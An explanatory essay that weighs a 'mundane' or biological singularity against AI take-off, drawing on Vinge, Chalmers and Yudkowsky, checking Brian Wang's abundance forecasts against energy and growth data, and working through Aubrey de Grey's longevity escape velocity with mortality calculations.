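# The "mundane" or biological singularity as an alternative to AI take-off

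## What a biological or "mundane" singularity would be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that nobody can foresee life beyond it. Most writers who use the term expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about. Some futurists think that life extension, genetic engineering, automation and synthetic biology (the design and construction of genes, cells and organisms) could change human life as much, without machines more intelligent than people. Brian Wang, who writes about future technology, uses "mundane singularity" to mean a world in which many ordinary technologies together deliver most of the singularity's promised benefits. Other writers describe a biosingularity, in which biologically enhanced people improve the enhancement methods and so produce even more capable people.

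### Two senses of the word

In the broad sense, a singularity is very fast change in how people live. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described such change in 1958 in terms that do not require a new kind of mind. Recalling a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann, he spoke of accelerating technology and "changes in the mode of human life" that seemed to approach a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

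In the narrow sense, which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made standard, a singularity is the creation of minds greater than human. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's recollection and judged that von Neumann had been thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This is close to a description of the mundane singularity, though Vinge thought such an outcome fell short. He also sketched a future in which computers grow very powerful but nothing ever "wakes up". He wrote that people would probably see it as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

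Later writers distinguished several senses of "singularity". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a very strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a moderate one, which he takes as the core, in which each generation of intelligent machines builds a more intelligent generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, described three schools of thought in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One extrapolates accelerating change along smooth curves, another holds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind would do, and the third expects a runaway in which intelligence improves itself. The three support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms, since extending a smooth curve to 2099 means assuming that smarter minds will neither break the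 trend nor act unpredictably. Evidence that technology in general is speeding up therefore does little to establish that self-improving intelligence will run away.

The narrow sense does not require silicon, however. Yudkowsky illustrated the runaway with people who have brain-computer interfaces and would probably use their extra intelligence to design better ones. A sufficiently powerful biological enhancement would also fit the definition.

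### AI take-off

An AI take-off is a rapid rise in AI capability, usually because AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work would also design better machines than people can, and its successors would do the same. Chalmers breaks this into three steps, in which AI reaches the human level, surpasses the most intelligent human, and then becomes superintelligent, which he places at least as far above the best human mind as that mind is above a mouse's.

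Speed can compound as well. Suppose machines design their own processors and need two years of their own working time each time they double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop the process before speed became infinite, but he sees no reason to think human thought is anywhere near those limits.

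The speed of an AI take-off would depend on which parts of the work AI takes over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, whereas expanding chip production requires new factories. In later annotations to his essay, Vinge called a transition of a few hundred hours a "hard takeoff" and one of decades, perhaps more than a century, a "soft takeoff". Biological advances could hardly compete with a hard takeoff once it had begun, but they would have time to develop alongside AI during a soft one.

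### Vinge's four routes

Vinge did not think that AI was the only way to superhuman intelligence. His 1993 essay listed four:

1. Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
3. The interface between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biological science finds ways to improve the natural human intellect.

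Vinge noted that the three computing routes depend on better hardware, and he based his forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years on the steady improvement of hardware. The biological route had no comparable trend behind it, so the forecast cannot be used to estimate when that route might succeed. In his later annotations, Vinge wrote that the biological route also depends on computer hardware, "although in an indirect way". He did not elaborate, but he most likely meant that biologists need computers to read and analyse genomes and to model cells. If so, a biological singularity would still depend on computing, though needing computers is a much weaker condition than needing a superintelligent one.

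By 2010 Vinge had lost interest in the biological route. His talk notes for an AI conference, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), list AI, the amplification of human intelligence by computers, networks that join computers and people, and a "digital Gaia" of sensors and processors spread through the physical world. The list omits biological improvements to the brain, and he remarked in discussing intelligence amplification that "biological life doesn't have legs". He offered little argument for that, though he did observe that the human side of any network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has far more room to grow.

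In his 1993 essay, however, Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than creating pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He had interfaces and networks in mind, and called them "more mundane than AI", but the reasoning extends to genetics, because someone can try to improve the existing human brain without first discovering how to build one.

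### Three biological claims

People who speak of a biological or mundane singularity make at least three different claims, and success in one would not establish the others.

Wang claims that a wide range of ordinary technologies, none of them revolutionary by itself, could make people far richer, healthier and more capable. This claim about abundance concerns only the broad sense of singularity.

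The ageing claim is that medicine could stop people dying of old age. Its central idea is longevity escape velocity, in which medical progress adds at least one year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Aubrey de Grey, a biomedical gerontologist, argued for taking that prospect seriously in *Escape Velocity* (2004).

The claim about intelligence is that genetic or other biological methods could produce people more intelligent than anyone now alive, who would then find better ways to raise intelligence. The philosopher David Pearce calls this a "biointelligence explosion".

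Only the intelligence claim involves a loop in which the product improves its maker. Cheap energy or manufacturing can fund more research, and longer lives might keep good scientists working for more years, but neither makes researchers more able. An enhanced geneticist can surpass the ability of the people who enhanced her, and so improve on their work.

Escape velocity resembles this kind of loop in that each treatment gives a patient time in which researchers can find the next one. De Grey named the threshold the "Methuselarity" in *The Singularity and the Methuselarity* (2009) and predicted that once medicine had passed it, the rate of improvement needed to hold off age-related death would gradually fall. Medicine could then slow down and still keep people alive, whereas progress in an intelligence explosion speeds up.

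A loop also does not guarantee an explosion. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers only half of one, the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to just two improvements. The intelligence claim therefore requires evidence both that enhancement is possible and that enhanced people would be enough better at enhancing people to keep the sequence growing.

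The sharpest objection to the ageing claim comes from inside the longevity movement. *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity*, a post on Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for longer healthy lives, endorses an argument by the writer Michael Anissimov. He found lives of 200 or 300 years very plausible and expected people now alive to see them, but he thought life extension had very little, if anything, to do with the Singularity. Technological progress may lead to both, but that connects them only loosely. Fight Aging! concluded that general progress will not deliver longer life by itself, and that people who want it have to work for it. Outsiders have been harsher about the stretching of the word. A critical blog post, *Aubrey de Grey, Technological Immortalism, and the Idea of a Longevity Singularity* (2008), joked that, judging by the field's press releases, taxes might prove more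 inevitable than death.

Anissimov is right about the narrow sense. A 300-year-old with an ordinary mind is not a superhuman intelligence, and de Grey did not claim otherwise. In a talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit, which appeared as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), he called escape velocity a "less dramatic" phenomenon than the singularity and compared it to the progress of aviation from the Wright brothers to supersonic airliners. The reply to Anissimov relies on the broad sense. De Grey estimated that ageing kills a hundred thousand people a day, and he expected upheaval to begin once people widely anticipated a cure, well before one existed. That seems reasonable, since someone who expects to be healthy at 150 has reason to rethink work, savings and children today. The change need not involve immortality. When Costello interviewed him about medicine,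 Vinge described a more modest scenario in which people do not live for ever but keep the resilience of youth.

In 1993, Vinge also linked long life to larger minds. He thought a mind that stayed at the same capacity for a few thousand years would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, so anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to let their mind grow. On that view, the ageing claim eventually leads to the intelligence claim, but on a timescale that no forecast covers.

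### What "plausible alternative" can mean

Someone who calls biology a plausible alternative to AI take-off may mean any of three things.

One claim is that biology will arrive before AI. This claim has no definite meaning until its author names the goal, because biology might bring abundance or longer life sooner than AI but reach superhuman intelligence later.

Another reading is that biology is the fallback if AI stalls. De Grey held a version of this. He said that people would still reach the singularity if they had to rely on "biological hardware" and culture, and that progress without computers would still accelerate, "just with a smaller exponent". AI could stall for technical reasons. The strongest argument against the singularity, according to the annotated version of Vinge's essay, is that engineers may never organise software well enough to use the hardware they have. Chalmers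 also lists disasters, such as nuclear war, among the "defeaters" that could stop an intelligence explosion, but a nuclear war would wreck biology laboratories as well as computing centres. The fallback reading therefore requires an obstacle that blocks AI but not biology.

The remaining possibility is that society chooses biology as a substitute for AI. Chalmers's other defeaters, disinclination and active prevention, belong here because people might be able to build superintelligent machines but decide against it. De Grey was also drawn to this option. He was unsure that the singularity would be good, and suspected that "a manageable rate of progress", within the hardware that humans evolved with, might be best. A substitute has to be desirable and enforceable as well as feasible. In 1993, Vinge doubted that biology would be either enforceable or desirable as a substitute. He argued that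 competition would defeat any ban, and that amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", since evolution has left humans with a deadly attitude to rivals that a mind built from scratch might lack.

### When a forecast can be tested

Both camps have made predictions for decades, and the dates for some have passed. A forecast can be judged when its date has passed and an outsider can check the outcome.

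Many predictions fail one of these tests. De Grey said in 2006 that the upheaval over ageing "could be only ten years away", but saying that something could happen rules nothing out. An estimate from a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation has dates but no agreed outcome. Most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand, and another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Nobody can say for certain when hardware has matched the brain until it is settled how much computing a brain does.

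Forecasts that come as a range fall due at the far end. Four labels then cover the cases:

- Met: the outcome happened as stated and on time. Vinge wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence before 2005 would surprise him, and none appeared. (It was an easy forecast to get right.)
- Partly met: a substantial part of the outcome happened on time and the rest did not. If someone predicts that a gene therapy will be on sale and cheap by a certain year, and it is on sale at a price that few patients can pay, the forecast is partly met.
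- Missed: the date passed without the outcome. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.
- Not yet due: the date lies ahead. De Grey in 2006 gave a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity within 25 or 30 years, which runs to 2036.

Forecasts that come with odds or conditions are harder to judge. Good claimed only that his machine was more likely than not, so one miss cannot refute that claim, although a long run of misses by many forecasters would count heavily. De Grey made his estimate subject to good funding over the following ten years and added that unforeseen obstacles could stretch the wait to a century. If the funding never came, 2036 could pass without escape velocity and leave his conditional claim untested. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021. He had disowned the estimate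 by 2010, which speaks well of his willingness to change his mind, but the forecast still counts as missed.

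## The case for abundance from many ordinary technologies

Brian Wang set out the abundance argument in 2008 on his blog, Next Big Future. He expanded it in April 2012 and published the fullest version in about 2014. He was answering critics who doubted both superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecule-sized machines to build objects atom by atom. Futurists had based most of their promises on these two technologies, so anyone who thought both impossible could dismiss the promises too. Wang supposed, for the sake of argument, that neither would arrive, and asked how much of the promised future people could still have.

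Wang's answer was most of it, provided that people developed a long list of technologies that already existed or seemed close to working. Because the list is long, the argument can still hold if several of the technologies fail. The length also makes the argument hard to refute, and the best way to test it is to check the numbers and dates he gave.

### Nine goals

Wang named nine things that people hoped to get from a singularity:

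1. economic abundance
2. radical life extension
3. physical and cognitive enhancement
4. robots that work in the bloodstream
5. supermaterials, far stronger or lighter than today's
6. open access to space
7. the elimination of pollution
8. much better computers
9. objects that change shape on command

He defined abundance as $250,000 of purchasing power a year and 100,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy for each person. For life extension, his goal was longevity escape velocity, where life expectancy rises by more than a year every year.

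These are averages for everyone on Earth. An income of $250,000 is roughly ten times the present world average, so the typical person would live better than most people in rich countries do now. The other goals are vaguer, since almost any progress in materials or computing would count towards them and an outsider could not easily tell when engineers had reached them.

### How the technologies combine

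*We are about to enter an age of outright abundance* (2012), a repost of Wang's version from that year, gives the start of his list. It begins with "pro-growth policies", followed by more efficient energy use through superconductors, a better grid and thermoelectric devices, which turn heat into electricity. Wang then lists an "energy revolution" of mass-produced nuclear fission, fusion and "maybe cold fusion", followed by additive manufacturing (3-D printing). He also includes robotics, automated transport and synthetic biology.

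Each technology would lower a cost that holds back the others. Cheap energy lowers the cost of producing metals, fresh water and fertiliser. Printers can shape parts without custom tools, robots can assemble and deliver goods with little human labour, and engineered microbes might make fuels and chemicals that now come from oil. Policy matters because governments decide whether companies may build the reactors and run the driverless vehicles. Wang marked policy "variable and uncertain by region", so by his own account the technology alone would not be enough.

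He also wanted much denser cities. A grid of 100 by 100 towers, each with 200 storeys, would provide homes and offices for a billion people in a square ten miles on a side, with 100,000 people in each tower and 500 on each floor. Wang noted that companies were already making skyscrapers in factories. Using this method, the Chinese company Broad Group put up a 57-storey tower in 19 working days in 2015, but its plan for a tower of about 200 storeys in the same city never got past the foundations.

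Wang estimated that larger cities, robots, driverless vehicles, faster broadband and new energy could together raise world output over twenty years to more than three times what it would otherwise be. He also estimated that global growth could reach 12–18% a year from 2020 onwards, which is much faster than the first estimate requires. If the economy would otherwise grow by about 3% a year, growth of 9% would triple output relative to that path in twenty years. Growth of 12% would multiply it by five, and growth of 18% by fifteen.

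World economic growth has not come close to this range. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) cites the International Monetary Fund's figure of 3.2% for 2025, against an average of 3.1% over the previous ten years. Wang wrote only that growth "could" reach the higher range, so the claim can't be strictly judged right or wrong, but growth in the early 2020s does not support it. At 3.1% a year, the world economy would take about 75 years to grow tenfold. If the population also rises, it would take longer for the average person to become ten times richer.

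Wang conceded that new technologies would still go through a normal cycle of adoption, with years between the first working product and mass use. The economist Eli Dourado makes the same point about productivity in *Notes on technology in the 2020s*. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that does not come from extra labour or capital, was 2.1% a year in the United States between 1947 and 1972, but only 0.17% a year from 2005 until he wrote. In his view, scientific breakthroughs cannot raise that rate until companies build products, get past regulators and expand production.

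This concession separates Wang's scheme from an AI take-off. Software can spread to millions of users within days, while reactors, vehicles and buildings must be built one at a time and usually replace something that still works. Even if every item on the list succeeded, abundance would probably take decades to arrive.

### The energy goal in numbers

Wang's energy goal of 100,000 kWh per person a year is the easiest to check. Ten billion people would need one million terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kWh) a year. The world used 31,779 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), so output would have to rise about 31-fold.

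Electricity alone is too small a base for comparison, however, because Wang's figure also covers transport and industry, which still run mostly on fuel. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, put the total supply of energy in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or about 167,000 TWh. But that total overstates the useful supply, because roughly two-thirds of it is lost, mostly as waste heat, before it can do anything useful, whereas an electric motor or heater uses nearly all the power that reaches it. If people received their 100,000 kWh as electricity, the fairest comparison would be with the third of today's energy that does useful work.

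| Measure | World total in 2025 | Increase needed | Yearly growth to get there in 20 years | Yearly growth to get there in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 31,779 TWh | 31-fold | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| All energy supplied | about 167,000 TWh | 6-fold | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| Energy that does useful work | about 56,000 TWh | 18-fold | 15.5% | 6.0% |

Actual growth is much slower. Electricity demand rose by an average of 2.7% a year over the decade to 2024, and at that pace it would take about 130 years to reach a million TWh. *Global power demand to accelerate in 2026 and 2027, IEA says* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects growth to rise to 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. The agency's forecast for India in 2026 is 7%. To meet Wang's goal in fifty years on the electricity measure, world demand would have to grow at that rate throughout. The twenty-year version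 looks out of reach on any of the three measures.

Nuclear fission, the most developed part of Wang's energy revolution, has barely grown since 2006. Reactors produced 2,660 TWh that year, a record that stood until 2024 (World Nuclear News, *Record-breaking year for nuclear electricity generation*). Output in 2025 was 2,702 TWh, less than 2% higher, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). The association, which represents the industry, thinks capacity could reach 1,457 gigawatts by 2050. If those reactors ran as steadily as today's, they would supply about 1% of Wang's million TWh.

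Solar power has done far better. Fulghum and colleagues found that it grew from 256 TWh in 2015 to 2,778 TWh in 2025, an average of 27% a year. At that rate, solar alone would reach a million TWh in about 25 years. But after roughly ten years, it would match all the electricity the world uses now, and from then on it could grow at 27% only if people found uses for 27% more electricity every year. A cheap source can take over an existing market quickly, but Wang's goal requires a market many times larger.

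Storage, which makes solar power useful after dark, has also advanced. Fulghum and colleagues report that battery costs fell by 20% in 2024 and another 45% in 2025, to less than half of what they were before. The batteries installed in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. This is strong evidence for Wang's general idea that familiar technologies can change an industry once factories make them in large numbers, though his choice of fission and fusion to lead the change has fared badly so far.

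### Four forecasts that have come due

Wang also gave dates for more exotic devices, sometimes repeating the targets of the companies developing them. Four of those dates have passed.

The earliest forecast, a "3-D fax" built from claytronics by 2012, counts as missed. Claytronic material would consist of many tiny computers that can move around one another and cling together, so a lump of it could take the shape of an object scanned elsewhere. New Scientist (2005) described the project, then three years old and led by Seth Goldstein of Carnegie Mellon University and Todd Mowry of Intel. Mowry imagined people carrying a small lump that they could turn into "a million different things". MIT News (2012) reported on a similar project by Daniela Rus and Kyle Gilpin, who wanted a box of "smart sand" to copy a model buried in it. They tested their algorithm on cubes about 10 millimetres across,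 which are too coarse for a convincing copy of most objects. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) was still presenting the 3-D fax as a future possibility in November 2016. An ordinary scanner and 3-D printer can already send a shape from one place to another, but the printed copy cannot turn into something else afterwards.

DNA nanorobots were forecast to be working in humans by 2019. These are strands of DNA folded into a container that opens when it meets a particular molecule, such as one found on a tumour. Suping Li and colleagues came closest in 2018, when they used the robots to carry a clotting agent into the blood vessels of tumours in mice. The treatment cut off the tumours' blood supply and slowed their growth, and the robots appeared safe in pigs. Nobody had reported a successful human trial by the end of 2019, so this forecast was also missed, but the animal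 results suggest that the idea was sound and the date too early.

Hewlett-Packard (HP) planned to have its "Machine" ready by 2019. The design centred on a vast shared memory built from memristors, components that keep their data when the power is off. In 2017 the company's successor, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, showed a prototype with 160 terabytes of shared memory, but it used conventional memory chips because the memristors were not ready. The company never sold the Machine as a product. Wang included it as an example of what memristors would make possible, so it is fairer to call the target missed than partly met.

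The last forecast was that IBM would make a chip on the scale of the human brain, also by 2019. Measured by neuron count, it was off by a factor of more than a thousand. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had one million artificial neurons, and the system of 64 TrueNorth chips that IBM delivered to the US Air Force in 2018 had 64 million. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

Four misses out of four is a poor record, though the sample is small and leans towards the least ordinary items in Wang's scheme, which had a heading for things that were "not so mundane". Each device needed a new kind of component to work before anyone could manufacture it in bulk. Solar panels and batteries already worked, and manufacturers mainly had to make more of them at a lower price. The misses therefore count against Wang's judgement of laboratory prototypes more than against his argument about mass production.

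Automated driving lies between the two groups. It looked speculative in 2008, but Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Wang was right to expect driverless vehicles, though they still make up a tiny share of the world's traffic.

### Whether the list is still free of AI

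Robotaxis also weaken the case for treating Wang's list as an alternative to AI, because they depend on AI themselves. A driverless car has to recognise a cyclist half hidden by a van and predict what she will do next. Engineers do this with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in many examples, because nobody has managed to write adequate rules by hand. Robots that sort mixed parcels or handle unfamiliar objects also depend on machine learning. Older factory robots can repeat a fixed movement without it, but they were common long before 2008 and did not raise incomes to anywhere near $250,000.

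Wang excluded superintelligence but not all AI. The list still fits his definition because a self-driving taxi cannot design a better taxi. The distinction matters most if AI progress stops at today's level, since companies could keep building robotaxis and warehouse robots with existing software. If society gave up machine learning altogether, it would lose those machines but keep its solar panels, batteries and reactors.

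Vinge raised a more serious difficulty in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, which imagines a future where strong AI never arrives. Other advances that needed "something like AI for their greatest success" also fail, and people come to call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". His example was the general-purpose nanotechnology assembler, which Wang had already given up, but the same reasoning applies to robotics. To raise average incomes tenfold, machines would have to take over much of the work that people now do in kitchens and hospitals and on building sites, and nobody knows how much general intelligence that requires. If it requires a great deal, the economic goal depends on strong AI, which Wang hoped to do without.

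The energy goal depends less on AI. Evans and Nam report that data centres, which run AI along with the rest of the internet, used 2% of the world's electricity in 2025 and accounted for 15% of the growth in demand. The electrification of industry, heating and transport contributed far more to that growth. Solar and battery factories may well use AI to improve their products, but both industries were growing quickly before modern AI systems existed.

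Wang has since moved AI to the centre of his forecasts. *Now is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* (Wang, 2025) compares three rates of growth in computing. Under Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to double in power about every two years, computing grew a thousandfold in twenty years. The computing power devoted to AI then grew fivefold each year, or about 15,000-fold in six years. Wang describes a third phase that began in April 2024 with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. More computing does not by itself produce a superhuman mind, and Wang's new expectation of superintelligence does not refute his 2008 argument. That argument concerned what people could achieve if AI failed to arrive, which by February 2025 he no longer seemed to think likely.

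## The case for escaping ageing through repeated medical advances

Wang adopted longevity escape velocity as his goal for life extension, but the reasoning behind it comes mostly from de Grey. In his 2004 paper, de Grey argued that ageing is an accumulation of damage and that doctors could one day repair much of it. He argued that the first repairs could be imperfect as long as they kept patients healthy until researchers developed better ones. On this view, the speed at which treatments improve matters more than any single cure.

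*Interview with Aubrey de Grey* measures escape velocity by how many more years a person can expect to live at their current age. Life expectancy at birth, the figure in most news reports, is a poor guide because it also rises when fewer babies die.

### Repairing damage after it forms

De Grey describes ageing as a chain in which metabolism, the chemistry that keeps the body alive, produces damage as a side effect, and the damage eventually causes disease. In a 2009 talk, he compared three places where medicine could intervene. Geriatric medicine treats the diseases, but the damage behind them keeps building up, so the task gets harder every year. Gerontologists have traditionally tried to adjust metabolism so that it does less damage, but de Grey thinks nobody understands metabolism well enough to do that safely. He would leave it alone and periodically remove the damage before there is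 enough to cause disease. He compares this to maintaining a Volkswagen Beetle. The car was no sturdier than average, but many Beetles still run after 50 years because their owners look after them unusually well.

He calls his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). It covers seven kinds of damage, each with a proposed repair:

- Lost cells: replace them using stem cells.
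- Harmful cells that do not die when they should: destroy them.
- Mutations that lead to cancer: delete the genes that let tumour cells divide without limit, and restock the body's stem cells from time to time.
- Mutations in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food: place working copies of the affected genes in the cell's nucleus.
- Waste inside cells: supply enzymes that digest it, perhaps taken from microbes.
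- Waste between cells: stimulate the immune system to clear it.
- Chemical cross-links that stiffen tissues such as artery walls: break them with drugs.

The LEV Foundation, the research organisation de Grey now leads, still makes the same case for repair in *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*. Slowing the build-up of damage leaves existing damage in place, a particular drawback for patients who start treatment late in life.

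### How one treatment buys time for the next

De Grey expected the first repairs to be incomplete. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, he explained that a drug might break some kinds of cross-link but not others, and that gene therapy could not yet reach every cell (de Grey, 2007). Repeating the same therapies would therefore work less well each time.

De Grey gives the example of a 60-year-old whose treatment makes her biologically 20 years younger. By 80 she is biologically 60 again, but she has about 20 years' worth of the "easy" damage that the treatment can remove and 80 years' worth of the "difficult" damage that it cannot. The same treatment might now take off only ten years, and the next round even less. He thought that such therapies, if nobody improved them, would add at most 30 to 50 years of life.

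However, researchers have had 20 years to work on the difficult damage. If they can now repair half of it too, she leaves her second treatment biologically younger than she left her first, despite being 20 years older. This can continue as long as each new set of therapies arrives in time.

Mice could not escape ageing this way. De Grey imagined a therapy that triples the remaining life of two-year-old mice from one year to three, which he calls "robust mouse rejuvenation". The mice would need a better therapy two years later, and researchers could hardly improve it by then. Humans age slowly enough that researchers working at the same pace would develop better therapies in time to save them.

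A small difference in age could therefore make a large difference to how long someone lives. De Grey compared ageing to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack that gains power during the fall. Patients who received the first therapies only just in time might live 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, while people slightly younger might never become frail. He calculated that if death rates kept falling by 10% a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

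### The threshold in numbers

The 10% figure comes from the Gompertz law, the observation that an adult's risk of death rises exponentially with age. The risk at age x is a·e^(bx), where a sets the overall level and b sets how fast the risk rises with age. With b at about 0.09 per year, the risk doubles roughly every eight years.

Now suppose that medicine lowers the death rate at every age at a steady rate r. After t years, someone who began at age x is t years older but also benefits from t years of progress. Their risk is

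a·e^(b(x+t)) × e^(−rt) = a·e^(bx) × e^((b−r)t)

If r is smaller than b, the person's risk keeps rising and their remaining life expectancy keeps falling. If r equals b, about 9% a year, progress exactly cancels the effect of growing older. De Grey's 10% is the same threshold with a slightly higher value of b.

The table applies this formula to a 60-year-old whose risk of dying is 1% a year, which is fairly typical of a rich country.

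| Yearly fall in death rates (r) | Time for the person's risk to double | Yearly risk at 80 | Expected years left at 60 | Expected years left on reaching 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 years | 6.0% | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| 2% | 9.9 years | 4.1% | 24.8 | 12.1 |
| 5% | 17.3 years | 2.2% | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| 9% | never | 1.0% | 100 | 100 |

Official life tables usually resemble the top row, because they assume death rates will stay at this year's level. Progress of 2% a year adds only about three years to that figure, and 5% adds about twelve. The gains grow very quickly near the threshold. At 8%, the 60-year-old could expect about 60 more years, and the last percentage point before the threshold would add about another 40.

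Even at 9%, she would still face a 1% risk of dying every year, and half of the people in her position would die within 69 years. To live for 1,000 years on average, people would need a constant risk of 0.1% a year, close to that of a young adult today. Medicine would have to make them biologically younger and then keep them that way.

Slowing ageing is less powerful than repair in this calculation. *The new biology of ageing* distinguishes treatments that lower the overall level of mortality from those that make it rise less steeply with age. If a drug halved the steepness of that rise from age 60 onwards, with no other progress, a 60-year-old would gain about ten years. That would be a huge success by the standards of medicine, but her remaining life expectancy would still shrink as she aged.

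Death rates have so far fallen much more slowly than 9% a year. Väinö Kannisto and colleagues reported in 1994 that, in most developed countries outside Eastern Europe, death rates above the age of 80 had fallen by 1–2% a year for women and 0.5–1.5% for men since the 1960s. The encyclopedia article *Aging and Longevity, Biology of* notes that death rates at middle and older ages fell exceptionally fast in the 1970s, but forecasters who extended that trend were too optimistic. De Grey expects a sudden break from the historical trend when the first effective repairs arrive, rather than a gradual acceleration to the threshold. The historical record can neither confirm that nor rule it out.

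### How fast the repairs would have to improve

In *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns* (2007), the programmer Chris Phoenix and de Grey used a simulation to estimate how quickly therapies would have to improve for people to escape ageing. They assumed that people age mainly because interacting side effects of metabolism build up inside the body, arguing that the environment has relatively little effect on lifespan. Their model closely reproduced the spread of ages at death in populations well protected from other causes of death. They then added therapies that repair the damage, and concluded that a plausible rate of improvement could extend healthy life indefinitely once the therapies had passed a threshold of effectiveness.

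De Grey estimated that therapies would need to double in effectiveness every 40 years at first, and more slowly after that. By doubling, he meant halving the damage that the therapies still cannot repair. The requirement sounds modest, since 40 years is about the time between Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic and Concorde's first flight.

A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If each year of life adds one unit of damage and the latest therapies can remove all but a fraction u of it, a person aged A is left with u × A units after treatment. A year later A has grown by one, so u must shrink by about one part in A to keep the total from rising. At 60, u must fall by 1.7% a year, which halves it in about 42 years. At 120, it need fall by only 0.8% a year and can take 83 years to halve.

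This also explains why medical progress could slow down after the Methuselarity, a name that de Grey credits to his friend Paul Hynek. One more year adds proportionally less to the damage a 120-year-old already has than to the damage a 60-year-old has. De Grey nevertheless thought that the Methuselarity would change human lives more suddenly than the technological singularity, because people would have grown used to remarkable computers long before any singularity, whereas their life expectancy would suddenly go from rising gradually to having no definite limit.

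The figure of 1.7% a year, which seems far easier to achieve than a 9% fall in death rates, applies only once doctors can already repair most kinds of damage. Each treatment then clears most of the damage that has built up since the last one, leaving researchers to deal only with the remainder. Today's patients have no such treatment. The simulation therefore models what would happen after a first set of therapies, and provides little evidence about how difficult those would be to develop, which is what most of de Grey's critics dispute.

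### The dispute over the repair programme

De Grey complained in *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress* (2005) that ageing research received far too little public money, and argued that open discussion would help. Twenty-eight scientists replied in the same journal with *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005). They pointed out that none of the proposed therapies had been shown to extend the life of any organism, let alone a human, and considered it wildly implausible that the programme would turn old people into young ones within their lifetimes.

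The February 2005 issue of Technology Review carried a critical profile of de Grey by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland. In *Aubrey de Grey Responds* (de Grey, 2005), de Grey objected that Nuland had spent very little of their time together discussing whether the programme was feasible. The magazine then tried to settle the matter by offering a $20,000 prize, half of it funded by de Grey's own foundation, to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was too wrong to deserve serious debate.

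Preston Estep and eight colleagues submitted an entry in 2006 calling SENS pseudoscience. They listed features common to pseudoscientific plans for longer life and thought that most or all of them applied to SENS. The judges decided that no entry had met the standard, but the magazine paid Estep's team $10,000 for making the best case. The test favoured de Grey, since his critics had to prove that the idea was not even worth discussing. The judges regarded SENS as untested and did not endorse it.

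The hostility continued, and Finkel (2010) reported in *Life Begins at 140* that de Grey infuriated many of his peers, some of whom objected to anyone calling him a gerontologist. But his critics also had several substantial disagreements with him.

One objection is that a treatment powerful enough to undo ageing might have side effects worse than the problems it solves. De Grey replies that the damage is inert at first, so doctors can remove it without interfering with the body's normal chemistry. That is plausible for waste between cells, but much less so for his cancer proposal, which involves deleting genes. Healthy stem cells also use some of those genes, so his plan has to restock the stem cells.

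Another question is whether damage causes ageing. *DNA- and telomere-damage does not limit lifespan* (2021) relies on experiments with rapamycin, a drug that makes normal mice live longer. It did not help mice that were dying of molecular damage, which suggests that normal mice die of something else. The article adds that antioxidants and extra protective enzymes, which ought to reduce damage, usually fail to extend life. De Grey can accept much of this. He also expects antioxidants to fail, and his seven categories include lost cells and stiff tissue as well as broken DNA. But if normal ageing comes mainly from biological processes that continue too long, doctors might achieve more by turning those processes down than by repairing their effects.

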